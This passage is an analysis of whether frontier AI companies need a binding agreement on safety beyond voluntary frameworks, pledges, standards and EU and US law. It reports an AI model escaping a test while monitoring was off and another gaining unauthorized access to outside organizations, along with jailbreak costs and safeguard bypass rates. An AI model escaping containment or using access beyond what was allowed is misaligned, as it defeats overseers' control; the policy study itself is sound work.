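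In November the Frontier Model Forum introduced a common method for scoring jailbreaks, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. An assessor scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works across tasks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares the method to CVSS, the system security teams use to score flaws in ordinary software.

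The method could make warnings much more useful, since a company that receives reports of fifty jailbreaks needs to know which to fix first. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. Its members wrote the first version without outsiders, which the guidelines allow at the start of a project if competitors can participate at major milestones. The Forum is taking public comments by email until December 21, but this is a fairly weak form of participation. The announcement doesn't set a score at which a company should delay or withdraw a model.

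Formal standards bodies are further behind. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invited companies, academics and civil society in June to help write INCITS 594, a US framework for the risks of frontier AI. ANSI accredits the committee that runs the project. ISO/IEC 23894 offers international guidance on managing AI risk, but the INCITS catalog entry describes it as adaptable to any organization that develops or uses AI. A standard broad enough to suit both OpenAI and a bank with a chatbot will not specify when a model is too dangerous to release.

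The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have focused on the high-risk uses of AI that EU law regulates, such as hiring, rather than on frontier models. Frontier developers can instead rely on the EU's code of practice. A company that signs a contract in 2026 therefore cannot cite a finished European or international standard as the alternative it rejected, though it may have to reconsider once one exists.

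*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares companies' own frameworks with international risk-management standards and suggests that each could strengthen the other. The frameworks are quick to write and contain concrete thresholds, while general standards are developed more slowly and with more participants. An official standard that adopted the frameworks' best thresholds would make company policies comparable. It would also reduce the erosion of commitments, because it would be harder for one company to rewrite on its own.

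Borak reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic pushed for industry-led rules in September. Such rules can meet the conditions for lawful standard-setting where they concern testing and cybersecurity, but not where they coordinate the pace of development by obliging companies to wait. Companies that write their own rules may also choose easy ones, as Schinkel warned about sustainability agreements.

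One way to avoid this problem is to base the standard on what the best companies already do. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for safeguards made up only of defenses that developers already use in their products. Companies would struggle to argue that these defenses are impractical, and they would not need to negotiate the level of the standard with their rivals.

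### Knowledge, safeguards and verification

Standards are the better tool for disclosure. Outsiders cannot now compare companies' cyber test results, but they could if every company reported them in the same format. A contract could impose that format, but the washing-machine label shows that companies can compete under a common measure without agreeing on how well they must score. The Forum's confidential exchange does not help the public until somebody publishes the results.

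Voluntary information sharing comes closest to matching a binding contract when it is used for warnings. It may even work better, because a company that faces a penalty for late warnings has a reason to argue that an incident did not require one. The Frontier Model Forum similarly thinks legal liability would discourage members from speaking openly. This is plausible, although the Forum is not neutral, since it represents the companies that would bear the liability. The voluntary arrangement lacks proof that it works quickly. The Forum could provide this without revealing secrets by publishing the median time between a member's discovery of a serious flaw and the other members' repairs.

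The evidence on minimum safeguards is worse. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's attempts. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to provide such help for less than $300. Musk's company is not in the Forum, but Google helped found the Forum and had by then belonged to the sharing agreement for sixteen months.

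The gap remained in November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical misuse at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried twenty times would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against Google's model and a 25% chance against OpenAI's. Perhaps the gap would be wider without the Forum. But companies that know about the same attacks evidently do not put the same effort into stopping them, and more sharing will not fix that. With a common standard, customers could at least see which company falls short.

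Standards also help with verification because a fixed test with a fixed pass mark leaves less room for dispute than a phrase like "adequate safeguards". A binding agreement would need the same precision, so companies that want one would have to write most of the standard anyway. Someone independent must still test the model that the company sells, and neither a standard nor an information exchange between companies gives evaluators access to it.

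### Holding back when a rival does not

Neither shared information nor technical standards oblige a company to wait. In the two-company game, A gains 1 by releasing no matter what B does, even if A knows every jailbreak and both companies use the same tests. The Forum's public accounts of its agreement mention no release that a member delayed because of something it learned.

Both tools can still reduce the pressure to release early. Suppose A needs three months to build adequate safeguards alone, but only one month with tested designs from other companies. If the advantage of releasing early shrinks in proportion, it falls from 1 to about one third. A fine or reputational loss of slightly more than a third would then make A wait, instead of one greater than 1. An assessor should therefore measure first-mover disadvantage after the companies have shared what they lawfully can, because part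 of the delay they complain about may be avoidable.

A standard can also work through customers. If banks and hospitals refuse to buy models that fail a recognized test, a company that skips the safeguards loses those sales, without its competitors having to promise anything. Each customer must decide independently, and the AI companies must not press others to boycott models that fail, because the European Commission treats such pressure as a restriction by object. As with disclosure, customers will demand safeguards most strongly against harms to themselves, whereas companies most want a binding agreement for harms to third parties.

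Sharing can also make restraint harder, as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests, because rivals who are warned about a capability of concern learn that it is within reach. This is another reason to share how an attack works but not how capable the next model is.

The companies themselves do not claim that such cooperation is enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger safety and security standards across the industry, but on pacing it proposes combining collective action with government measures that "shift incentives". A company arguing for a private contract could quote this as an admission that standards alone will not produce restraint, but a competition authority could respond that the remedy OpenAI asks for comes from governments.

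## Testing voluntary codes backed by law

Governments already provide part of the remedy that OpenAI asks for. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks. California requires large developers to publish safety policies and follow them. These laws apply whether or not the companies sign a contract, so an assessor should credit a contract only with what it adds to them.

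Under the 2023 guidelines, an agreement is not indispensable for meeting a duty that the law already places on each company. A contract's benefits can therefore count only where it goes beyond that duty, for example by requiring a more demanding test or by also covering models never sold in Europe. If a signatory skips a test that the law requires, the obvious remedy is for the regulator to act.

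This argument is weaker where the legal duty is vague. A duty to "mitigate" risks leaves unclear whether company A must hold back its June model for one month or three. The companies could also argue that a duty achieves nothing if nobody enforces it. It is too early to say that the AI Act is not enforced, because the Commission has had the power to enforce its rules for these models for only four months.

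### The AI Act's duties and the code of practice

The strictest duties concern "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows what Article 55 then requires of the developer:

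- Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not specify a capability at which a company must stop, or a score that a model must reach.

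Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that fills in much of the detail of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signing is voluntary and that signatories can show they comply with the Act by adhering to the code. The duties bind every developer that puts such a model on the EU market.

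The code's Safety and Security chapter turns those duties into a procedure. A signatory writes a safety framework, gives it to the AI Office and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. It then tests each model against that level. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The signatory normally sends the AI Office a report on the model before release. The signatory may continue to develop or sell the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

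Parts of the chapter are much more precise than the White House pledge to "empower" safety teams. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

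As with the Seoul promise, each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the AI Office can read and challenge those criteria, which no one had the authority to do after Seoul.

Signing the code restricts competition very little, because each company makes its commitments to a regulator rather than to its rivals. But signatories also meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. If they discussed release dates there, the presence of an official would not excuse them, as in *French Beef*.

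### Who signed

| Company | What it signed | What it must show by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 15 others | The whole code | Nothing, if it adheres to the code |
| xAI | The Safety and Security chapter | Compliance on transparency and copyright |
| Meta | None of it | Compliance with every duty that applies to it |

DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list either. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It also gives up the legal certainty that signatories enjoy (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Bertuzzi expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines as well (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

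These incentives may explain why Mistral signed the code even though it never published the framework it had promised in Seoul. More companies seem to sign a voluntary code when refusing would make it more difficult to prove their compliance.

Meta's position matters for indispensability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers may sign the code at any time. If Meta wanted to join a private contract on minimum safeguards, a competition authority could reasonably ask why it had not first signed the code, which is already available and much less restrictive.

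### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus regulation. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

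The AI Office can demand documents, get access to models and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded companies on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

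A fine alone might not deter a company from releasing too early. For example, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million, so it would still come out ahead if releasing three months sooner earned it an extra €1 billion. In the two-company game, where releasing early is worth 1 more than holding, this fine would reduce that advantage by at most 0.6, and by less if the company thinks it may escape detection. The threat of withdrawal is a stronger deterrent because withdrawal can remove the gain from releasing early.

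The maximum fine for breaking Article 101 is 10% of turnover, more than three times as high. A company that compared only the maximum fines would therefore fear an unlawful pause more than an unlawful release.

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission make one company's promise binding by decision, without an agreement between rivals. It applies when the Commission has serious concerns about a model and the company offers to reduce the risk. Company A could then no longer weaken its promise on its own, which is much of the protection a contract would give, yet it would have promised nothing to company B. However, companies can use this route only once the Commission has started talks about a particular model's risks.

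The regulator's capacity is another limit. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that they can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. However, the companies they have to supervise employ many more specialists.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

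The first serious test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026: OpenAI's Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

The AI Office had already sent some requests for information by early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models' use. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that the security questions include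 whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. This is useful evidence about voluntary disclosure because two of the companies with the best records did not volunteer everything the regulator wanted, even under intense public scrutiny. It is not known what was missing, so the gap could be minor.

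Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the exemption is very clear and that the law's drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office will not police testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

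The wording partly supports both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to manage risks that stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. It would be odd if a company with models on the EU market could ignore the dangers of developing them. However, IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that it does not yet have duties for an unreleased model.

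The European Commission concedes elsewhere in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the Commission's reading cannot settle the dispute.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, the Commission had found no infringement.

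The outcome will affect the case for a private agreement. If the exemption covers everything that happens during testing, the Act does not ensure that testing is safe, and rival companies could more easily argue that they need common rules for containing their agents. If the Commission's reading prevails, the companies already have a legal reason to prevent escapes, and they would have to show what a contract would add. In either case, they would need to show why shared technical guidance on containment was not enough.

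### Published policies in California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required any developer that has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

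SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to violate its own safety framework. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general can ask a court to decide whether the company's reading of its framework is right. This removes one advantage that a contract had over a company's own policy. But the $1 million penalty is small, at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law covers.

SB 53 does much less to prevent erosion. A company can materially change its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Company A could still raise its threshold above the June model, publish its reasons and release the model lawfully. Anthropic ended its unconditional commitment to pause less than two months after the law took effect. Having to publish such changes may embarrass a company, but the law lets the company decide what its policy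 says.

EU law offers more protection here because the duty to mitigate systemic risk doesn't change when a company rewrites its framework. If A raised its threshold, it would still have to satisfy the AI Office that the June model's risks were acceptable. This protection depends on the AI Office's willingness to reject a large company's judgment, which no public decision has yet tested.

### What existing law secures

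The EU and California have made disclosure partly compulsory. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, while most of what the EU collects goes to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. Developers would still need a common reporting format to publish comparable figures, but they would not need a contract with one another.

Incident reports also go to the authorities, not to other developers. Under the code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's confidentiality rules do not prevent authorities from issuing warnings, so the AI Office could alert other companies to a flaw without revealing whose model had it. Rivals would then not need to exchange the information themselves. But the Act does not guarantee that the warning would reach them in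 time, and members of the scientific panel fear that many incidents go unreported.

The law is most useful for minimum safeguards. It covers xAI and Meta as well as the companies that signed the whole code, whereas a contract would cover only those that chose to join. This leaves little reason for a contract that repeats the Act's requirements. A contract that set a demonstrably higher standard could still add something, but Google's weak results in the autumn's misuse tests suggest that enforcing the existing duty should come first.

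The AI Office can require companies to give it access for verification, a power no voluntary evaluator has. But if the Office says nothing about company B, company A cannot tell whether B has complied or nobody has checked. The Office could fix this by publishing a short verdict on each model.

The AI Act still largely fails to cover restraint by one company while its rivals advance. A law can overcome first-mover disadvantage because it binds both A and B, and the Act does this for any safeguard it clearly requires. But it sets no waiting period. If A believes that its safeguards need three more months and the AI Office accepts B's in June, B can release its model and take A's customers. The Act also doesn't clearly limit what companies do with a new model before release, so it offers no substitute for Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A company can also release a model in the United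 States first, and a pathogen made with its help could spread to the EU.

A binding agreement could add most here, but the companies would find it awkward to defend. Each signatory of the code must conclude that a model's risks are acceptable before selling it in Europe. To defend a contract that delays the same model, the companies would have to explain what danger remains and why they did not deal with it before reaching that conclusion.

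## Weighing the voluntary measures together against a binding agreement

A company can use several voluntary measures at once. Anthropic, for example, has a safety framework, signed the Seoul pledge and the EU's code of practice, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and gives outside evaluators access. An assessor therefore has to compare a binding agreement with the whole combination, including improvements that the companies could realistically make. The assessor must also assume a realistic agreement, not one that every developer signs and nobody breaks.

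### What the measures achieve in combination

| Benefit | Safety frameworks | Joint pledges | Shared information and standards | Legal duties and the EU code | In combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Good, but hard to compare | Good, but often late | Could supply a common format | Partly compulsory | Close to a match |
| Shared warnings | Weak | Little evidence | Good, but speed unknown | Authorities can warn others | Probably a match |
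| Minimum safeguards | Each company sets its own | No common minimum | Tests expose the gaps | Strongest, but enforcement is new | A match if regulators enforce the law |
| Verification | Mostly under the company's control | Evaluators since autumn 2026 | Clear tests reduce disputes | Compulsory access, no public verdicts | Partial, but improving |
| Restraint while rivals could advance | A few weeks | Almost none so far | Some relief from the pressure | Only where the law clearly requires a safeguard | Short delays only |

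The measures work better together than separately because one can make up for another's weakness. Suppose company A commits in its framework not to release its June model until the model's safeguards against biological misuse work. A common standard can define the test for those safeguards, and an outside evaluator can run the test and publish the result. California's law forbids A from breaking its own framework. If A loosens the framework in May, the AI Office can still object that the model's risks are unacceptable.

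Most of the voluntary measures date from 2026. The lapses of 2023 to 2025 happened under a weaker combination of measures than today's, so they support the case for a binding agreement less than they first appear to.

Most of the measures also share a weakness in that they start from a threshold the company wrote itself, which only the AI Office can reject. Even together, the measures do not assure A that B will also wait.

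Companies could improve on this without promising one another anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests that, until governments act, independent bodies could review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards "via voluntary mechanisms". If A and B each signed up with such a body and it published its verdicts, A would know a good deal about whether B was meeting its commitments. B's freedom not to sign up is no disadvantage compared with the contract, which B could also refuse to sign.

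### What a realistic binding agreement would look like

The penalties in a contract are enforceable only if the contract is valid. A company that released early could resist paying the penalty by arguing that the agreement was void because it failed one of the four conditions. The signatories might not learn whether their contract was binding until a court ruled on a breach, perhaps years later. Until then, the contract would depend partly on reputation and trust, as a pledge does.

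A contract also needs tests, thresholds and assessors, many of which do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the federal regime that OpenAI proposed in June for specifying how federal law would override state law far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds or assessor institutions "on which everything else depends". Rival companies would have to settle the same details among themselves. The Forum's members needed about a year just to agree on how to share safety information.

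In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for frontier developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which they would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The call describes the framework as a supplement to government action. The Assembly's support would not protect the companies under EU competition law, just as the French minister's encouragement did not protect the farmers' federations in *French Beef*.

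A realistic agreement would therefore cover perhaps five large American developers, rely on partly untested measurements and carry penalties that might not be valid. It could still be worth having if it removed the fear that makes those companies reluctant to wait.

### Sorting the lapses by cause

A binding agreement can remedy lapses caused by fear of rivals, because it gives each company some assurance that the others will hold back too. It helps much less when a promise is vaguely worded, a company cares too little to keep even an easy promise, there is political pressure to move faster, or a developer never signs.

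How much of an advantage keeping a promise would have given rivals helps show why a company broke it. Publishing a policy on time gives rivals almost no advantage, so fear of them rarely explains a delay. Rivalry is a much better explanation when a company weakens a safeguard days after a competitor's launch and its internal papers discuss lost customers.

| Lapse | Most likely cause | Would a contract have helped? |
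|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ended its unconditional commitment to pause | Fear of rivals, by its own account, with other causes | Probably, in part |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some safeguards depend on what rivals do | Fear of rivals | Yes, if the careless rival signed |
| Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before a release | Uncertain: a sound correction or convenience | Uncertain |
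| Google published a model card three weeks late | Vague drafting, perhaps also haste | Only with a fixed deadline |
| OpenAI and a watchdog disputed which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed | Vague drafting | A court could have settled it, but clearer wording would have prevented it |
| OpenAI narrowed its evaluators' access | Uncertain: worry about leaks or weak will | Only by defining the access |
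| xAI finished its framework three months late | Probably weak will | Only if xAI signed |
| Eight Seoul signatories published no full framework | Probably weak will | No, since they would be unlikely to sign |
| OpenAI's model escaped from a test while monitoring was off | Misjudged capability | No |

Fear of rivals clearly drove only the first two of these nine lapses. But those two matter more than a late document because they bear directly on whether a company will hold back while others advance. In both cases the companies changed their rules rather than breaking them, so a contract would have helped only if it also stopped them from revising their policies.

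Even the clearest case has several possible causes. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed a lack of effective regulation as well as competition, which points to legislation as a remedy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi gives a less flattering explanation: Anthropic had already altered some requirements "when inconvenient".

GovAI point out that Anthropic's 2023 policy also had an escape clause, which allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless developer. The second version widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. People discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* still disagree about whether Anthropic ever meant to pause while others carried on. If it did not, a contract would have had less of a commitment to preserve.

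GovAI also point out that under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a threshold meant expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. A contract that imposed a financial penalty for releasing such a model would strengthen that reason, so someone outside the company would have to decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

Binding rules can be vague too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office of a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the legal duty is unclear. OpenAI did not report despite the risk of a large fine, so adding a penalty to an unclear promise is unlikely to be enough.

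None of the nine lapses clearly came from political pressure, but such pressure remains a risk for any private agreement. A government worried about falling behind China could press the signatories to speed up, and they might find that harder to resist than a claim from a competitor.

### The European carmakers' target

Frontier AI companies have been making safety promises for only about three years. Other industries have longer records.

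In 1998 ACEA, the association of European carmakers, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 level. Japanese and Korean carmakers' associations set themselves the same target for 2009. CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules* explains that the European Commission saw no competition problem with ACEA's promise and threatened binding legislation if the carmakers missed the target. The World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* complains that the costs would probably fall unevenly on manufacturers, but the public could not see how.

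Emissions fell quickly at first. ACEA and the European Commission's *Monitoring of ACEA Commitment on CO2 Emission Reduction from Passenger Cars* (2002) put the average at 185 grams in 1995 and 164 in 2001. Then progress almost stopped. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010) shows a fall of one gram between 2004 and 2006, from 160.7 to 159.7. In 2008 the average was 152.3, so ACEA had delivered about 73% of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean carmakers came within three grams of their target in 2009, partly because of the recession.

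The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced the promise with a legal target of 130 grams, which applied to 65% of new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. The Commission had announced its plan for a law in February 2007. ACEA's average fell by 11.9 grams between 2007 and 2009, before the target applied to any cars.

The prospect of a law probably helped, but it was not the only cause. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe’s Cars?* (2009) also credits record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions, and buyers chose smaller cars during the recession.

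Like the AI companies, the carmakers were a few large rivals whose products harmed people other than their customers. Voluntary measures look worse for AI in one respect, because a safety promise that one of five companies ignores may bring almost no benefit, whereas delivering 73% of a cut in emissions brings roughly 73% of the benefit. They look better in another, because a safety framework at least makes one company responsible for its own models, whereas ACEA's members shared a single average and each could leave the effort to the others.

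The carmakers also had ten years to meet their target, and according to Transport & Environment, their failure was already fairly clear by 2006. AI companies might produce several generations of models before there was equally clear evidence that voluntary commitments had failed. Once the evidence against the carmakers was clear, the EU passed a law rather than asking them to write a stricter contract among themselves. The episode therefore supports regulation more than a private agreement.

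### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required them to keep reducing waste, for example, but not by any particular amount. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, much as AI companies do under their frameworks.

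When King and Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the industry association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the program's requirements. They note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors can impose on one another for breaking a collective agreement. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

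King and Lenox examined whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used official reports on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release. They counted a facility as relatively dirty if it released more than this.

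The companies that joined were dirtier than their peers, and they then improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. The second finding is less certain, because membership no longer had a statistically significant effect when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record over time. That method depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did, since participation grew only from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The safer conclusion is that the program did not make its members improve faster.

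The program may still have done some good. Non-members improved faster after it began, perhaps because activists and customers turned their attention to them, and the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have reported their releases more accurately, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three general problems with such programs. Poor performers may join to improve their image, members may stop trying after joining, and companies may leave the effort to others. The first problem has not been the pattern in AI, where the Forum's members scored much better on the White House commitments than other signatories did. The second is more serious, because a company that belongs to the Forum and has signed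 every pledge looks responsible however weak its safeguards are. Google, with its weak results in the misuse tests, fits this description.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's safety. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful. It had fewer members than the chemical association, its members competed less, and a powerful regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its assessment of a company to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

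King and Lenox suggest that programs like Responsible Care may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as regulators or independent certifiers. Competitors make poor enforcers because they could use penalties to hurt one another. Frontier AI is starting to resemble the nuclear arrangement, with evaluators inside the companies and an AI Office that can fine them, although AI companies compete much harder than nuclear companies do. If this works, a public authority could impose the penalties that Responsible Care lacked, and the companies would not need a contract to provide for them.

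### Why the appliance makers stopped

The washing-machine agreement worked well. CECED (2004) reports that the average new machine used 0.208 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of laundry in 2001, well below the target of 0.24 for 2000. The manufacturers made similar commitments for dishwashers and water heaters, and the European Commission (2001) noted that nearly all European producers had joined them.

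In 2002 they turned to refrigerators and freezers. Each participant promised to withdraw its least efficient models by the end of 2004 and to bring its own average down to a set level by 2006. This design was stronger than the carmakers' shared average because no participant could rely on a competitor's progress.

The European Commission (2009) confirmed that the manufacturers had met the refrigerator commitment, but the manufacturers did not renew it. Imports from China, India and South Korea had grown, and the association feared that it could no longer bring important sellers into an agreement or stop them from free-riding, so it asked for binding legal standards instead. The European Commission's *Summary Impact Assessment* (2009) adds that EU enlargement played a part and that the market had become "too scattered" for a fair agreement. According to the European Commission, conditions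 had been much easier for washing machines in the 1990s, when imports made up only 5–7% of sales.

The agreements were probably only part of the reason appliances became more efficient. For 15 years, energy labels had encouraged shoppers to buy efficient refrigerators, and the Commission expected large further savings even if it did nothing more.

The appliance makers' experience supports the case for a binding agreement on AI but also shows its main limit. The manufacturers kept a demanding promise when they could measure compliance, an outsider collected the figures, and almost every seller took part. They abandoned it when too many sellers were outside it. Any agreement that American AI companies are likely to sign would not include capable Chinese developers from the start.

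### Five companies and an outsider

A simple calculation shows how much depends on companies that have made no promise. Suppose five companies each promise to hold back a dangerous model, and each keeps its promise with probability p. If their decisions are independent, all five keep their promises with probability p⁵. Suppose also that a sixth company has made no promise and holds back with probability 1/2.

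| Chance that each company keeps its promise | All five hold back | All five and the outsider hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, under a pledge | 59% | 30% |
| 98%, under a contract | 90% | 45% |

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliable such promises are. Even if each company seems likely to keep its pledge, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the five will break it. The contract adds 31 percentage points to the chance that all five hold back. With the outsider included, the gain falls to about 16 points.

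A voluntary pledge that all six companies join could achieve more than a contract that binds only five. If each company kept the pledge with probability 0.9, all six would hold back 53% of the time (0.9⁶), compared with 45% under the contract. An AI company that expects a contract to deter a reluctant rival should take this into account.

Companies watch one another and face the same pressures, so they tend to keep or break promises together. If all five always did the same thing, the pledge would hold 90% of the time and the contract 98%, a gain of only 8 points. The real gain probably lies between 8 and 31 points, and an assessor who multiplies the probabilities as if the companies acted independently will overstate it.

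Lapses can also spread. If the other four companies release as soon as one does, the pledge still holds 59% of the time, but when it fails the public faces five dangerous models at once. If the companies lapse independently, a failure involves only about 1.2 of the five on average. This difference matters a great deal if every further model adds to the danger, but little if a single model is enough to cause the disaster.

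Even a perfectly reliable contract cannot correct a mistake that all its signatories make. If all five companies use the same test and it misses the dangerous capability one time in ten, the contract's 90% falls to 81%, because the test can fail even when every company complies fully.

Finally, the contract may make the outsider less willing to hold back, because it can win more customers by releasing while its five rivals wait. If its chance of holding back fell from 50% to about 33%, the contract would do no better than the pledge.

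### A binding term no wider than the gap

The case for a binding term is strongest when leading companies would delay a release by more than a few weeks if they could trust one another to do the same. A term limited to this situation might bar a signatory from releasing a model that can reliably help an amateur make a pathogen until its safeguards pass a published test or 90 days go by, whichever comes first.

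The term is triggered by one dangerous capability, because a trigger such as "rapid progress" or "serious risk" would invite the disputes that vague pledges have already caused. An independent evaluator decides whether a model has the capability, which reduces a company's incentive to avoid declaring it. The term applies only to the company whose model has the capability, so company B can keep selling and improving a less capable model while company A waits. If B's next model has the same capability, B must wait too, so A does not lose customers to an equally dangerous product.

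The 90-day cap limits the delay to each model, but the agreement as a whole also needs an end date. The washing-machine agreement ran for about four years. Two years would suit AI better because safeguards, evaluators and laws are changing so fast that a restriction could soon become unnecessary.

An independent monitor would collect the test results and publish only whether each signatory was complying. The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers did a similar job for the appliance makers. Appliance makers could also challenge each other's energy figures. The two companies talked first, and if they could not agree, they accepted a third-party laboratory's answer. AI companies should skip the talks and send disputes straight to a third-party laboratory, because talks about an unreleased model could reveal when it will launch.

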